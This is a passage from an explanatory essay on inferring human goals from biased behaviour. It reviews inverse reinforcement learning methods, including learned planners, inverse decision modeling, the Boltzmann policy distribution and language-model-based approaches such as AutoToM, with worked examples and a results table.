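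For comparison, one other observer assumed that the demonstrator was noisy-rational, and another assumed that it was optimal. Both used the same kind of network, trained on simulated behaviour of the assumed kind, so that the network's imperfections would affect them equally. A third used an exact noisy-rational planner instead of a network. The table shows the reward an agent earned by planning perfectly for the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum possible.

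| Demonstrator | Learned, some rewards known | Learned, no rewards known | Noise assumed | Optimality assumed | Exact planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 91.1 | 87.5 | 74.4 | 86.4 | 96.1 |
| Sophisticated | 91.8 | 87.9 | 77.1 | 87.5 | 96.7 |
| Short horizon | 81.0 | 82.6 | 77.0 | 82.8 | 87.5 |
| Noisy, no bias | 91.4 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 8.5 | 8.7 |
| Noisy and naive | 98.5 | 75.8 | 77.3 | 52.8 | 47.7 |
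| Noisy and sophisticated | 98.8 | 77.0 | 74.5 | 51.5 | 48.0 |
| Average of all twelve | 89.5 | 86.4 | 79.7 | 67.0 | 71.9 |

Both ways of learning the planner did better on average than either assumption. For noisy discounters, however, learning without known rewards was about as good as assuming noise, and only learning with known rewards did much better. Noisy discounters are probably the most realistic demonstrators in the table, since real people are both tempted and erratic. To infer what such people value, an observer would therefore need many tasks in which it already knows the rewards.

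Shah and colleagues called their findings mixed. When the demonstrator was optimal, the exact planner recovered 98.1 per cent of the reward, compared with 86.9 per cent for the network with known rewards. They concluded that the loss from using a network is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias, and that observers will need a middle ground between learned planners and known biases for the foreseeable future. They also thought that if we knew all of people's biases, using that knowledge would be better than learning the biases from data.

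Their full results are more favorable to learning than this verdict. The exact planner did best for all six demonstrators without noise, but it did very badly for some of the noisy ones and had a lower average than both learned planners. It seems to have been set for too little noise. An exact planner with a better noise setting might have done best again, but the experiment didn't include one.

Shah told Filan that the score depended mostly on whether the observer had found the most valuable square, so an observer could score well and still be wrong about many of the other squares. The demonstrators were also simulated, and each had the same bias in every task. Shah and colleagues consider this a strong assumption, because people probably have different biases in different tasks.

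### Good predictions from a worthless goal

Shah and colleagues also trained the planner and the rewards together without starting the planner close to optimal. Planning with the inferred rewards then earned only 2.6 per cent of the possible reward, little better than a random reward function, which Shah told Filan would earn about zero on average in these grids.

Yet this version predicted behaviour best. The researchers moved the walls, kept the rewards in place and tested how well each method predicted the demonstrator's moves on the new maps. For the optimal demonstrator, this version was right 72 per cent of the time, compared with at most 64 per cent for the other methods. It was also the most accurate for the naive and sophisticated discounters.

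A model can predict behaviour correctly even when it has inferred the wrong goal. Here, the model passed a test on held-out behaviour in altered environments, which should expose a wrong goal. It passed because its flexible planner could turn a meaningless reward function into the right moves. Such tests are more useful when the planner is rigid, because a rigid planner has fewer ways to compensate for a wrong goal.

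This version's reward score was 2.6 per cent for all twelve demonstrators. Either the inferred rewards hardly depended on the demonstrator, or the table contains a mistake.

### A few numbers in place of a list

One middle ground is a planner with a few adjustable numbers, each covering a range of biases. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, divide everything that determines a person's behaviour into two parts. The analyst fixes one part, such as what the person ought to value, and infers the other from behaviour. In their main example, the person acts to maximise

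expected utility − a × departure from default actions − b × departure from neutral beliefs − c × surprise

The number a measures how inflexible she is, and a high value keeps her close to her default actions. A small positive b makes her optimistic, because she can easily adopt whatever beliefs make her prospects look best, and a negative b makes her pessimistic. A high c makes her avoid surprising changes of mind.

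They illustrate this with simulated doctors who decide whether to test a patient again or give a diagnosis. A test costs 1 and is right 70 per cent of the time. A correct diagnosis is worth 10 and a wrong one −36. Half the patients are ill, so for a doctor who knows the tests' accuracy, the probability of illness rises to 0.700, 0.845 and 0.927 after one, two and three positive results. Diagnosing illness is worth 0.845 × 10 − 0.155 × 36, or about 2.9, after two positive results and about 6.6 after three.

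An unbiased doctor in the simulation waits for the third positive result. Two biased doctors stop after the second, one because she overestimates how much the tests reveal and the other because she needs less evidence before committing to a diagnosis. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning attributes both early diagnoses to less concern about mistakes. For both doctors, a wrong diagnosis is actually 3.6 times as bad as a correct one is good, but the method infers a ratio of 2.7 for the first and 2.6 for the second. The model of Jarrett and colleagues distinguishes the two doctors.

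The method can detect biases without a list of them because the analyst specifies what the doctors value. This makes it unsuitable for finding an unknown goal, since a doctor who cared less about wrong diagnoses than the analyst assumed would appear biased.

The same problem affects Jarrett and colleagues' analysis of real decisions about 1,737 patients in an Alzheimer's study. They fixed the cost of a brain scan and the value of reaching a confident conclusion, then inferred the doctors' biases. The doctors appeared optimistic overall but nearly neutral when diagnosing women, patients over 75 and carriers of a genetic risk factor. If the doctors valued a confident conclusion more for patients at higher risk, the model would still have to describe this as a difference in optimism. The researchers present the three numbers as a useful description of behaviour and don't claim that the numbers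 explain how doctors think.

*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) makes a smaller change. It keeps the noisy-rational rule but makes the noise parameter depend on the state, so a person can be reliable in one situation and erratic in another. This replaces a list of biases with the assumption that errors differ only in how often they occur. It would help with a driver who is careless only in car parks, but not with a smoker who makes the worse choice more often than the better one.

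### Treating repeated mistakes as one habit

The noisy-rational model treats each choice as a fresh draw, which is why the ten visits to café B seemed like ten pieces of evidence. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, apply the random element to the person's whole policy instead:

P(policy) ∝ exp(α × expected total reward of the policy)

A person draws a policy once and then keeps to it. Good policies are more likely than bad ones, but someone who draws a slightly bad policy will keep making the same mistake.

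Laidlaw and Dragan give the example of a commuter who takes a longer route to work four days in a row. The noisy-rational model still predicts the shorter route on the fifth day, while their model predicts the longer one. To put numbers on this, let p be the share of days on which she takes the longer route, and let the shorter route be worth 1 more per day. Each possible p gets a weight proportional to exp(−p), based on its average daily value. The predicted probability of the longer route is 0.42 before any observations and 0.81 after four days of seeing her take it. Under the noisy-rational model with α = 1, it stays at 0.27 however often she takes that route.

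Real tasks have too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan train a neural network that turns a set of random numbers into a policy, and reward it for producing policies that are good and varied. They then train a second network on thousands of simulated runs to predict a person's next action from what they have done so far.

The method was tested on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchens, the noisy-rational model predicted people's moves no better than chance. The policy model adapted to each player during a single game of less than three minutes, and did nearly as well as a network trained to imitate people on a separate set of games.

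The reward was known in these tests, and Laidlaw and Dragan left inferring an unknown reward to future work. The two-café example suggests what they might gain from it. If the observer treats her visits as a habit, again valued by its average per visit, ten visits to B raise the odds that she prefers B to only 2.3 to 1, compared with 22,000 to 1 for the noise-only observer. More visits never raise the odds above 2.7 to 1, because the observer counts the habit as evidence only once.

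That protection depends on how strongly α favours good policies. If the observer values a habit by its total over ten visits, the upper limit rises to 22,000 to 1. The evidence still favours B, the wrong goal, so the method only reduces the observer's confidence in it. Instead of using a catalog, the method assumes that people are consistent and choose policies close to the best. The smoker is consistent, but his policy is a poor one if he wants to quit.

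### Letting a language model propose the explanation

In the methods so far, a researcher decides in advance what the planner can represent. Some recent work leaves this decision to a language model, which has been trained on many explanations of why people do things. The 2025 method that correctly inferred the restaurant-goer's taste for Japanese food uses a language model to propose what he might like and to estimate how probable each of his moves would be under each proposal. It then combines these estimates using Bayes' rule. The researchers didn't have to write out the possible preferences, but they still fixed the overall form of the model.

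*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) also lets the language model choose the form. Given a story and a question about someone in it, the language model first picks the variables that seem relevant, such as the person's goal and what they can see. It then proposes values for each variable and estimates the probabilities that connect them, and the method calculates an answer by Bayesian inverse planning. If the answer is too uncertain, the method adds another variable, such as the person's belief, or includes earlier events. It keeps an addition if the gain in certainty outweighs the extra complexity.

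Zhang and colleagues tested the method on five sets of questions about what people in stories, videos or simulated households believe, want or will do next. It outperformed earlier methods and language models that reasoned without it. The tests include false beliefs but weren't designed to cover temptation, hyperbolic discounting or short planning horizons, so they don't show whether a language model would add the right bias when a person's failing isn't a false belief.

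The rule for adding variables could also fail for people like the woman at café B. After ten visits, the model without beliefs assigns a probability close to 1 to her preferring B, but adding the possibility that she thinks A is closed makes her preference very uncertain. A method that selects models for certainty and simplicity would choose the first model, which is wrong. It would avoid this mistake only if the language model included her beliefs from the start, which it might well do, since closed cafés are a familiar kind of story.

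These methods still depend on a list of biases, but the observer now relies on the language model to think of the right explanation and judge how well it fits. This seems most promising for failings that people often describe in each other, such as giving in to temptation or not knowing that a shop has closed. It is less promising for failings that people tend to overlook, because the text a language model learns from will rarely mention them.
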